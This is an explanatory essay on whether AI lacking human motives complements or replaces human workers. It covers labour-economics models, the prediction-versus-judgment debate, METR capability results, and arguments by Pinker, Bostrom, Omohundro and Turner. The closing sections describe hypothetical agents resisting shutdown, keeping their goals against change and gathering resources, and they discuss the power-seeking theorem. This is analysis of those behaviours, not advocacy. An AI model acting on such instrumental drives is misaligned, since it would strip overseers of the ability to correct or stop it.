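# Whether Machines Without Human Motives Complement or Replace People

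## What complement, substitute and motive mean

Since the first computers, economists and engineers have disagreed about whether thinking machines will make human workers more valuable or replace them. One argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) will assist people rather than replace them because machines have no human motives, such as wanting a wage or envying someone's job, and that people will still decide what the work is for. The investor Peter Thiel, who calls computers "tools, not rivals", presented a popular version of this argument in his business book *Zero to One* (2014). According to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, Thiel argues that the competition for jobs comes from workers around the world, who want more than subsistence, while computers process data well, make decisions poorly and have no desire for flashy cars or fancy dinners.

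The argument moves from a premise about what machines want to a conclusion about jobs, and usually to another about who stays in charge. Each step depends on words that people use loosely.

### Three ways to lack human motives

A motive is an actor's own want, such as hunger, a desire for pay or status, or care for someone. Saying that machines lack human motives can mean at least three things.

A machine "without human motives" can mean one that has no wants of its own, so it seeks no pay and consumes nothing for pleasure. This is Thiel's meaning, and it is mainly a claim about demand. Workers spend their wages on food and housing and so compete with other people for them, while machines do not. But a data centre uses a great deal of electricity, for which it competes with households, and the income a machine earns goes to its owner, who has human wants to spend it on.

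"Without human motives" can also mean that a machine has no inherited drives. Natural selection left people with fear, a desire for status and, in some of them, an urge to dominate. Engineers build machines through a different process, so a machine might take orders without resentment and have no wish to give them. This meaning concerns conflict between machines and people, which would matter even if machines were paid.

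Lacking human motives can also mean having no concern for what people value. A nurse who cares about a patient notices things that the care plan left out, while a system without that concern has only its instructions and training to go on. This kind of lack is worrying, and people who worry about AI cite it at least as often as people who welcome AI cite the other two kinds.

Wanting pay and caring about other people are separate motives. A hospice volunteer cares a great deal and seeks no pay, while a mercenary wants pay and may care about nobody. An argument that a machine will do us no harm therefore needs more support than the fact that it wants no salary.

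### Goals, jobs and decisions

Motives also differ from goals. A goal is the outcome a system's behaviour aims at, whoever set it and whether or not the system wants anything. A thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees. A chess program has the goal of checkmate and pursues it with a persistence few human players could match, though nobody supposes it wants to win. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps and uses tools with little human direction. An AI agent given a sales target may plan, retry and work around obstacles for hours. So a machine without motives can still do much of what a motivated employee does, including things its owner did not intend. Some writers also argue that nearly any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and stay in operation, whether or not it wants anything. They call these instrumental goals.

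The word "replace" is similarly ambiguous. A machine can replace a person's work, or it can replace a person's agency, which is the ability to form one's own aims and make decisions that take effect. A dishwasher replaces its owner's work but not their agency. A machine can also replace agency without replacing work. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described large information and control systems that had started out as fully automatic projects but fallen short, leaving operators to do mainly what the designers had found infeasible to automate. The operators kept their jobs, but Licklider observed that they were "there more to help than to be helped", and suggested the name "humanly extended machines" for such systems. A count of jobs would not show that loss of agency. Evidence about whether machines leave people in work therefore settles little about whether they leave people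 in charge, and vice versa.

### Complements, substitutes and tasks

In economics, a complement is an input whose increase raises the value of another input, here human labour. A substitute is an input that can do another's work, so its increase can lower the other's value. Neither term implies a motive, so a machine can complement or substitute for people without wanting to help them or take anything from them.

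*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) gives everyday examples. Translation software that replaces the interpreter at a public event is a substitute, as is a chatbot that writes a website's marketing copy in place of a copywriter. The monitoring equipment in an operating theatre complements the anaesthetist, since neither is much use without the other. An AI-generated newsletter that a person must still check and edit falls in between.

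Most machines take over tasks before they take over jobs. A task is one piece of work and a job combines many, so the same machine can be a substitute and a complement at once. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, notes that automatic telephone switches eliminated the work of switchboard operators and created work for highly trained technicians and, later, programmers. The backhoe replaced men with shovels and needed a driver more skilled than any of them. Treating labour as a single quantity hides the fact that both machines complemented one kind of labour and replaced another, and that the people who lost the old tasks were not always the people who got the new ones.

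The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. According to research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, cited by Steele and Cruz, automating the expert tasks in an occupation opens it to more people and lowers its wages, while automating the inexpert tasks does the opposite. An occupation can grow even as machines do a larger share of its work, if cheaper output leads customers to buy much more of it and the remaining human part is hard to replace.

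Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another in production. An elasticity of 2 means that when machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms raise the ratio of machine work to labour by about 2%. Steele and Cruz give the example of an office that turns 10 units of software and 10 units of analysts' time into 10 reports. If the software becomes twice as effective, output rises to about 13.3 reports with an elasticity of 0.5, because the analysts' time limits it, and to about 14.8 with an elasticity of 5. The more easily software can replace analysts' time, the less the office's gains depend on having more analysts.

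### A worked example

What happens to wages takes a slightly larger model. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, uses a production formula which, without its term for the productivity of AI, looks like this:

Y = K^a [M^r + L^r]^((1−a)/r)

Here Y is output, M is machine work, L is human labour, and K is all other capital, such as buildings and vehicles. The exponent a is the share of income that goes to K, assumed here to be one third. The number r determines how easily machine work and labour replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1−r). In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output.

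Suppose K and L both stay at 1 while machine work rises from 1 to 8. Take r = 0.5 first, which is an elasticity of 2. The square root of 8 is about 2.83, so the sum in the bracket rises from 2 to 3.83. With these numbers the wage is proportional to the cube root of that sum, which goes from 1.26 to 1.56, a rise of about 24%. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, is two thirds divided by the same sum, so it falls from 33% to 17%.

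When r = 1, a unit of machine work does exactly what a unit of labour does. The sum rises from 2 to 9. The wage is now inversely proportional to the cube root of that sum, so it falls by about 39%, and the labour share drops to 7%. For comparison, the table also includes r = −1, where machines and people depend heavily on each other.

| r | Elasticity | Change in output | Change in wage | Labour share |
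|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | +47% | +161% | 33% to 59% |
| 0.5 | 2 | +138% | +24% | 33% to 17% |
| 1 | infinite | +173% | −39% | 33% to 7% |

The economy that gains the most output is the one where workers lose the most.

Why does the wage rise in one case and fall in another? Call the combined work of machines and people W, where W = [M^r + L^r]^(1/r). The wage then comes to

(1−a) × W^(−a) × (W/L)^(1−r)

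The term W^(−a) shrinks as machine work grows, because more work shares the same buildings and vehicles and each extra unit adds less. The term (W/L)^(1−r) grows, because an hour of labour contributes more when there is more machine work alongside it. This second effect weakens as substitution gets easier (as r rises) and disappears at r = 1. Together, the two terms give W an exponent of 1−a−r in the wage, so more machine work raises the wage when r is below 1−a and lowers it when r is above. If a is one third, the threshold is r = 2/3, an elasticity of substitution of 3.

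The labour share falls whenever r is above zero, which means an elasticity above 1. Between elasticities of 1 and 3, wages rise while the workers' share of income falls. In the middle row of the table, the worker earns 24% more than before, and the machine owners' share of all income has risen from a third to about half. Economists could describe that economy as proof that AI complements labour or that it displaces labour, and have the arithmetic right either way. Yango draws a related distinction. If a firm has a fixed order to fill, more AI means fewer hours of labour for any value of r, but if output can expand, the same AI can make each hour of labour worth more.

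The example holds other capital fixed, but over time investors would build more of it. With r = 1, if K grew 4.5-fold in step with combined work, the wage would return to its starting level. The labour share would stay at 7%, since K has no effect on it. The results also depend heavily on the elasticity, about which economists know little. Yango concedes that direct estimates for labour and AI are scarce and borrows from studies of capital in general, most of which find values between 0.4 and 0.7, with one at about 1.3. On that basis Yango puts the wage-cutting case well outside the plausible range. That seems too confident, because those studies measured how well older equipment replaced people, and the dispute is over whether AI will replace them far better. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all economically valuable work, would have an r close to 1 almost by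 definition.

The formula has no term for motives. Machine work enters as a quantity, so a robot that wanted a salary would count the same as one that wanted nothing. The absence of motives can therefore affect wages only indirectly, by changing how easily machines replace people or by changing the cost of machine work and thus its quantity.

### Where the idea came from

Two essays from 1960 set out most of the positions that people still hold. In one, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped for a partnership between people and computers like that between the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree needs the wasp to reproduce, and the wasp's larvae need the fig for food. Licklider had logged his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding figures, converting them to comparable units and plotting graphs.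 He proposed that computers do this preparation, while people set the goals, supplied the motivations, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

But Licklider said only that people would supply goals and motivations "at least in the early years". He thought it entirely possible that machines would in time outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he was willing to concede the distant future to them. He expected people and machines to work as partners during the "fairly long interim" before then. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do militarily significant thinking by themselves from about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

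As Langlois recounts it, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in his essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" that within much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically capable of performing every human function in an organisation, but still expected people to have work. He reasoned that if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, a firm will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. This is comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least of everything else. Simon expected people to keep work that needs flexible use of the brain, the senses and hands, or the legs on rough ground. Of these abilities, he expected the brain's problem-solving to be automated within a decade and the use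 of eyes, hands and legs to be automated last.

The predicted decade was badly wrong, but the predicted order has held up better. In 2002, Langlois defended Simon's division of labour with the further argument that it would always be profitable to build narrow machines that were brilliant at one thing and helpless at everything else. The commercial success of general-purpose AI models since then counts against that forecast.

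Licklider and Simon based the case for partnership on differences in ability, not on machines' lack of wants. Licklider saw the computer as fast, exact and rigid, and the person as slow, fallible and adaptable. Simon thought the size of the machine's lead varied from task to task. Thiel also argues from a difference in ability, but he adds that machines have no wants. If the abilities of people and machines converge, his argument has to depend more on that second claim.

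### What AI agents could do in late 2026

By November 2026 AI agents were close to skilled people, or better than them, at much of the work that a computer can check, but still worse at work that it cannot. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. It published its newest tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the earlier chart had shown the horizon doubling every four months, and some abilities have kept improving exponentially. Results were much weaker on open-ended work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful; models also did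 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which agents manage far shorter tasks on real work than the benchmarks would suggest. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so outsiders have to take much of that estimate on trust. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they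 still used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

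## The case that people must supply the aims

AI agents mostly begin work when somebody tells them what to do. One view is that this will stay true however capable they become, because a machine with no wants has no basis for ranking one outcome above another. It can find the cheapest route to Lisbon, but a traveller must first want to go there. Licklider's plan for people to set the goals rested on a similar idea. Some economists add that as machine work gets cheaper, good decisions about what to do with it become more valuable, so people who make such decisions well should gain. *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview summary from the research-management association IRI, gives the economist Ajay Agrawal's version of the argument, that machines excel at prediction but only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

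### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) turns this idea into a formal model that divides a decision into two parts, prediction and judgment. Prediction means using known information to generate new information, such as the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Judgment means working out how much each possible action would be worth in each possible situation. In the model, a person has to spend time and effort discovering these payoffs, which textbook decision theory takes as known.

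In their example, a bank must approve or decline a card payment. Suppose a system puts the payment at 90% likely to be honest, and a fraud costs the bank 100. Approving has an expected cost of 10, a 10% chance of losing 100. The expected cost of declining depends on how much the bank loses by offending an honest customer. If it loses 5, declining costs 4.5 on average, and the bank should decline. If it loses 50, declining costs 45, and the bank should approve. The same prediction therefore supports either decision. The break-even loss is a little over 11, and the bank can't tell from the fraud prediction whether its own loss is above or below that.

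Better prediction can also make judgment less valuable, as the same example shows. If the system improves until it is 99% sure that the payment is honest, the expected cost of approving is 1, while the expected cost of declining is 4.95 or 49.5, depending on the cost of an offended customer. The bank should approve either way, so working out that cost no longer affects the decision.

Agrawal and colleagues get a different result because, in their model, a person may not know which action is better even when the situation is certain. For example, a family choosing a holiday values its usual cottage at 12 in any weather. A walking tour would be worth 20 if they loved it and 0 if they hated it. The summer is equally likely to be wet or dry, and for each kind of weather they are equally likely to love or hate the tour. They can find out which it would be only by thinking it through.

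Without a forecast or any thinking, the family takes the cottage and gets 12, since the tour averages 10. A perfect weather forecast alone changes nothing, because the tour still averages 10 in either kind of weather. If they think it through without a forecast, they discover one time in four that they would love the tour in both kinds of weather, and otherwise they stay with the cottage, for an average of 14. With a forecast as well, they need to consider only the weather that is coming, and half the time they find that the tour suits them, which raises the average to 16. The forecast therefore adds 2, but only if the family works out what it likes.

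This is the core of the case that cheap prediction raises demand for judgment, but it has an exception when judgment is very easy. In the model, thinking takes time and delay lowers the payoff. With the family's numbers, the value of the forecast rises as thinking gets faster, peaks at about 2.3, and then falls to 2 when thinking takes no time, because a family that can easily consider both kinds of weather has less need to know which is coming. In summary, the economists call prediction and judgment complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult", which leaves out this exception.

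A rise in the value of judgment also does not guarantee that the people who exercise it now will keep that role. Agrawal and colleagues discuss radiology, where a machine might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Somebody must still decide how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer. They leave open whether that person should be the radiologist, a doctor further along the chain or someone in a new occupation that combines radiology with pathology.

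### Learning judgment from past choices

The model's conclusion about human labour depends on the assumption that only people can exercise judgment. Agrawal and colleagues defended this assumption in 2019 by arguing that AI had no way to work out how people value outcomes, except in rudimentary experiments in closed environments.

But they also describe a way around it. Engineers know in advance what a self-driving car should do in most situations, so they can write that judgment into its software. People already know the best action in the most common situations and can specify it. Nobody knows the best action in the rarest ones, so a machine can follow a default as well as a person could. People still decide the situations in between, which come up too seldom for anyone to have settled them but often enough to be worth thinking about. Better prediction lets people apply judgment to more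 of these situations. It also gives firms a reason to study how people decide them, in order to automate those decisions too.

Past decisions reveal a good deal about values. Suppose the bank's staff have regularly approved payments with a 20% risk of fraud and declined those with a 40% risk. If a fraud costs 100, approving at 20% makes sense only if offending an honest customer costs at least 25, and declining at 40% makes sense only if it costs no more than about 67. More decisions would narrow the range. Some of what the bank calls judgment is also prediction, since records can show how many offended customers leave and how much they used to spend. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) uses another model, which assumes that people learn payoffs only by living through a situation. If that is right, a bank with records of millions of transactions may have more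 of the relevant experience on file than any employee remembers.

In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton report growing efforts to build systems that infer people's beliefs and preferences from their choices. They warn that behaviour can usually be interpreted in several ways. The bank's staff might have declined the 40% payments because they valued customers' goodwill at less than 67, or because their manager disliked paperwork. Chai and Railton add that people have the same difficulty interpreting each other, yet still cooperate, make agreements and sustain long relationships.

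A harder problem arises when nobody has recorded the outcome that matters. The Columbia economist Andrea Prat (2019) gives an example in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, a reply to the 2019 model. A university can train an algorithm on past students to predict applicants' grades, but it does not know how admitting students with high grades affects its long-term reputation and finances, which depend on what kind of people its graduates become. Applicants also change their behaviour once they learn what the algorithm rewards, so past data stop being a reliable guide. Prat concludes that cheaper prediction should push university leaders to ask deeper questions about what they want from admissions.

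I find this a convincing argument for thinking more about aims, but a much weaker one for the claim that machines cannot help with that thinking. The university's leaders do not know the link between grades and reputation either. They can decide how much reputation matters compared with, say, widening access, but that is a far smaller part of the work than the word "judgment" suggests.

### Where a machine's aims come from

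The philosopher Karim Jebari and his co-author Joakim Lundborg offer a deeper reason to think that aims must come from people in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020). They start from a standard account of action in which beliefs work like a map and desires like destinations. A better map helps a traveller reach a destination but does not supply one. By a desire they mean only a disposition to do whatever seems likely to bring something about, with no feeling required, which is close to what this report calls a goal.

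They argue that beliefs and desires respond to the world differently. Someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but looking won't make them want rain unless they already have a related desire, such as wanting the garden to grow. A machine can therefore form new beliefs by itself, while a new desire has to come from an existing one or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

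Jebari and Lundborg then distinguish desires by how productive they are, meaning how many situations they can guide. Hunger is highly productive. It makes a rabbit want to eat a lettuce it notices, and it will guide the rabbit in countless other situations. The chess program AlphaZero's desire to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position is far less productive. AlphaZero can derive from it a desire to advance a particular pawn, but not a desire to win matches in general, which might lead it to look for opponents. They conclude that, since narrow desires yield only narrower ones, a specialised system cannot turn itself into a general agent simply by becoming more intelligent.

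It is unclear how well this holds for systems that people train to follow broad instructions. Jebari and Lundborg concede that an instruction to make as many paper clips as possible would be highly productive, in that a machine with that goal could form a desire to remove anyone who might get in its way. They thought such a machine would probably exist only if someone set out to build a general agent, which they considered a remote prospect in 2020.

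Developers have since set out to build general agents. Chai and Railton write that people still set most agents' goals "for now", while the agents form sub-goals and plans. Someone might ask an agent to buy a cinema ticket for Friday, and the agent could check listings, read reviews, recall the person's tastes and pay. A household robot told to keep the kitchen stocked would have to learn what the family eats, check the cupboards, throw out expired food and place orders. Keeping the kitchen stocked is a productive desire in Jebari and Lundborg's sense, and a person can supply it in one sentence.

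None of this refutes Jebari and Lundborg's argument, because the aim still came from outside. But it makes the argument a much weaker reason to expect that people will still have work. A person who once gave fifty instructions a week may now give one a year. Training is also an outside influence, and it can shape a system's behaviour in ways that no individual chose. People owe their own basic desires to natural selection, which Jebari and Lundborg also count as an outside influence. So an aim can come from outside without its source having to keep supplying it.

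### One person, thousands of machines

Everyone has wants, so employers pay people for the scarcer skill of turning wants into good decisions, not for having them. If one person can direct thousands of machines, an economy could pursue only human aims and still employ few people to express them.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, provide a model that puts numbers on this. Each person has a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people become "workers", who take on projects and ask for help when they get stuck. More knowledgeable people become "solvers", who answer them. Each request uses up a fraction h of a solver's time. Since workers get stuck on a share 1−z of their projects, one solver can support this many workers:

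n = 1/(h(1−z))

In the model, AI is a supply of agents that all have the same knowledge and run on computing capacity. If h is 0.5, one person can support about 13 agents that can solve 85% of problems, or 2,000 agents that can solve 99.9%.

The most knowledgeable person earns the same in both cases. With h at 0.5, that person can deal with two hard problems in a working day, each worth one unit of output, and so earns 2 whether 13 agents are waiting for help or 2,000. But fewer people qualify as solvers in the second case, because a solver has to know at least as much as the agents. If knowledge is spread evenly across the population, the share of people who qualify falls from 15% in the first case to 0.1% in the second.

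Ide and Talamàs compare two kinds of AI. Autonomous agents can take on projects or give advice, while non-autonomous agents can only advise a person who is doing the work. The table shows wages in the model when knowledge is spread evenly and h is 0.5, the settings Ide and Talamàs use in their illustrations. One unit is the output from one solved problem.

| Kind of AI | Share of problems it can solve | Wage of the least knowledgeable | Wage of the most knowledgeable |
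|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous | 42.5% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous | 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Non-autonomous | 42.5% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Non-autonomous | 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Autonomous AI with modest knowledge hurts the least knowledgeable people. It competes with them for routine projects, and the best solvers stop helping them and support the machines instead. More knowledgeable autonomous AI helps them, because they can turn to it for advice. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases, since they get cheap assistants for routine work. People in the middle can lose even when the least and most knowledgeable gain. Someone who can solve 85% of problems earns about 1.00 before autonomous AI of the same ability arrives and 0.85 afterwards.

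Non-autonomous AI is best for the least knowledgeable people. It cannot do their projects without them, and its advice is free because the model has more compute than advisers can use. The most knowledgeable people do worse than they would with autonomous AI, since they lose cheap assistants and have to compete with AI for advisory work. Total output is also lower because the surplus compute sits idle. A rule that a person must begin every piece of work would therefore shift income towards the least knowledgeable and somewhat reduce total output.

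As in Yango's formula, motives play no part here, and the two kinds of AI differ only in whether they can take on work by themselves. Ide and Talamàs note that most real applications lie between the two extremes. As agents become able to handle longer projects alone, the autonomous rows become the better guide.

### Who finds the things worth doing

Even autonomous AI raises total labour income in this model, and nobody loses their job. This result depends on assuming there are always more worthwhile projects than people and machines can take on. Ide and Talamàs acknowledge that their model does not explain where projects come from. In an extension where compute exceeds the supply of projects, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

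Finding new projects may thus be where human aims matter most. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model tools that enhance mental work. They assume that such tools replace skill in carrying out a task, and find that the tools always complement opportunity judgment, the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve something, but may or may not complement other kinds of judgment. METR's finding that AI models designed no useful new tests of AI is consistent with this, since seeing what is worth testing takes a similar ability. But the finding is weak evidence about motives, because the models may have lacked skill, which has been improving quickly.

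The same economists, who are the leading advocates of human judgment, do not claim that its value will secure most people's jobs. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) studies an economy in which AI can do the work of human geniuses. At first the human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, if AI becomes nearly as efficient as they are, AI may displace routine workers completely. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, compares AI to an island of millions of geniuses who never stop working and accept modest wages. The economists expect AI to bring either abundant prosperity or profound instability, depending at least partly on choices people make.

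### Whether machines need human customers

Another version of the argument starts from demand. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as software that acts on behalf of human principals. It calls the demand for agents a derived demand, meaning that people want them for the sake of something else, as a baker wants an oven because customers want bread. One can extend this idea to the whole economy. Machines consume nothing for their own enjoyment, so all production must finally serve some human want. On this view, if machines took everyone's wages, firms would have nobody to sell to, so human workers can never become dispensable.

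The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Machines then take over most of the work, and workers receive 10 and owners 90. Total income is still 100, which is enough to buy everything the economy produces, but firms now make fewer family cars and more yachts, private clinics and rockets. Owners can also invest, which can use enormous amounts of output. A data centre needs chips, power stations and buildings, and its owner can use the proceeds to build another. There must still be people who want all this, but a few thousand could be enough.

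The argument has more force in the short run. If income moved quickly to owners who neither spent nor invested it, sales would fall and the economy would slump, which would hurt the owners too. Even then, no single firm would have a reason to keep workers it did not need, because it would pay their full wages while they spent most of the money on other firms' products. Governments could support demand by taxing owners and paying everyone an income, whether or not they had jobs.

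In a market, people's wants also count according to how much they can spend. Someone who loses their wages and has no other income wants food and shelter as much as before, but firms have no commercial reason to supply either. An economy could therefore go on serving human aims while most people's aims went unmet.

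## The case that machines without drives would not be rivals

A machine that gets all its aims from people could still come into conflict with them over how to achieve those aims or who gives the orders. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that the many people who expect a clever enough machine to try to take charge are confusing intelligence with ambition.

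### Where the wish to dominate comes from

Pinker treats thinking as a kind of computation and motivation as a kind of feedback and control, like a thermostat comparing a room's temperature with its setting. In his view, as in Jebari and Lundborg's, intelligence finds the means to a goal but does not supply the goal.

Some people want power for its own sake. Pinker traces this to natural selection, which shaped hormone-sensitive brain circuits in humans, and machines do not share that history. An engineer who builds a system to predict epidemics has no reason to make it want a mate or resent its owner. In a later version of the argument, Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker blames the fear of robots on a confused picture of intelligence as a wish-granting potion that some creatures have more of than others.

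The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Natural selection produced intelligence in people and other animals because it helped them survive. AI systems never went through that process, so they can be intelligent without having a survival instinct.

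If machines lack human drives, many ordinary causes of conflict disappear. A machine needs electricity and chips but does not need food or mates, and people do not have to compete with it for status because it does not want status.

But the argument has little bearing on jobs, because a machine with no wish to give orders can still do someone's work for less money. LeCun and Zador themselves list economic disruption among the real risks of AI and cite an estimate that AI could displace 47% of American jobs in the long run.

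Chai and Railton point out that natural selection favoured cooperation and concern for others as well as the urge to dominate, and that AI agents lack both. A person who could get a bonus by hurting a stranger may hold back out of sympathy or shame. A machine without human motives would have neither, so its developers would have to put something in their place. AI agents also learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up good and bad habits of speech and behaviour that nobody intended to give them.

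### Pinker's forecast

Pinker's 2015 essay also said that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been, and that progress was "hype-defyingly slow". He doubted there would ever be enough economic reason to duplicate the human mind. LeCun was similarly dismissive. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) reports him saying that until someone could see a path to autonomous systems with non-trivial intelligence, "we are arguing about the sex of angels".

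Pinker's forecast of slow progress has held up poorly, given how quickly AI agents have improved on METR's tests. It could still turn out to be right, since his dates run from 2030 to 2040 and agents remain weak at open-ended work. But someone who relied on his essay in 2015 would have been poorly prepared for 2026.

The speed of progress has no bearing on whether intelligence brings a desire for power, so Pinker's argument about goals does not depend on the forecast, but his argument about safety does. He expects engineers to build safeguards into AI as they did with table saws and food processors, learning from each version before they build the next. He considers the worry that a machine might pursue one goal, such as getting energy, at the expense of another, such as human safety, and replies that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions. That reply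 is much less reassuring if progress is fast.

### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, also warns against imagining machines as people. He borrows the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had apparently not asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like us than such an alien, because the alien would have evolved, as we did.

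Bostrom calls his version of Pinker's premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a system's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not remain intelligent for long.

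Pinker is reassured that intelligence and goals are independent, because a clever machine need not want power, but Bostrom worries that it also need not care about people. He adds that a machine with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human values.

Bostrom argues that very different final goals often call for the same means, so even a machine built to count sand could have a reason to interfere with people. A delivery robot that has to bring a parcel by noon will fail if someone switches it off at eleven, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death. It will also fail if someone changes its goal to sweeping floors, and spare batteries would improve its chances of delivering the parcel. Staying in operation, keeping the same goal and acquiring resources are therefore instrumental goals for the robot, and they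 would be for the sand counter too.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made much the same argument four years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives*. He calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless its builders explicitly counteract them. A machine with a harmless goal could therefore cause harm. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, because it keeps them out of trouble whatever else they want, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

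His comparison also suggests that an instrumental reason can be real but too weak to determine what someone does. Most people file their taxes, but few would rob a neighbour to do it, because other goals matter more to them. In *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a critic at Utrecht University sums up Omohundro's view as the claim that a goal-seeking system's goals always justify the means. That describes a machine with one goal and no competing considerations. Developers can try to add competing considerations, such as obeying a request to stop, but they have to make sure the machine still gives them weight when they interfere with its task.

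Some goals also discourage gathering power. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom himself notes that a machine might change its own final goals, and let others verify the change, if that made it a more trustworthy partner. He also assumes that the final goal extends some way into the future. A robot whose only goal is to answer one question in the next second has little use for extra resources.

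### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It models an agent's world as a set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward. The paper's theorem is about what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions.

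Suppose a robot in a hallway can either switch itself off for good or walk to a junction. From the junction it can go to the workshop, the kitchen or the garden, and it stays forever in whichever it picks. The robot is designed to maximize its average reward over the long run, so only its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the three places has it in the other 18, so staying on is best for three-quarters of these reward functions.

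The result comes from a symmetry. For any reward function that makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for the workshop, the kitchen or the garden gives three reward functions that make staying on the best choice. Turner and colleagues prove that similar symmetries produce the same tendency in much larger worlds, including many where someone can shut the agent down.

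They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and R(s) is the reward for being there. V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from that point on, with later rewards given less weight according to γ, a number between 0 and 1. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each reward is a random draw, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

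Pinker, as well as LeCun and Zador, are cited by Turner and colleagues as holding that only someone who mistakes machines for people could expect machines to seek power. Turner and colleagues answer with a robot that has no hormones and no history of natural selection, yet usually does better by keeping its options open.

But the theorem falls far short of showing that machines would take over. Walking to the junction counts as seeking power, as would a vacuum cleaner staying on so that it could reach more rooms, though neither involves control over people. The tendency also depends on how much later rewards count. If only the robot's next reward counted, switching off and walking to the junction would be equally likely to be best, because the three rooms beyond would not affect the result.

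The theorem is also about optimal policies, which real systems at best approximate. Turner and colleagues leave extending the theory to the policies machines learn for later work, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

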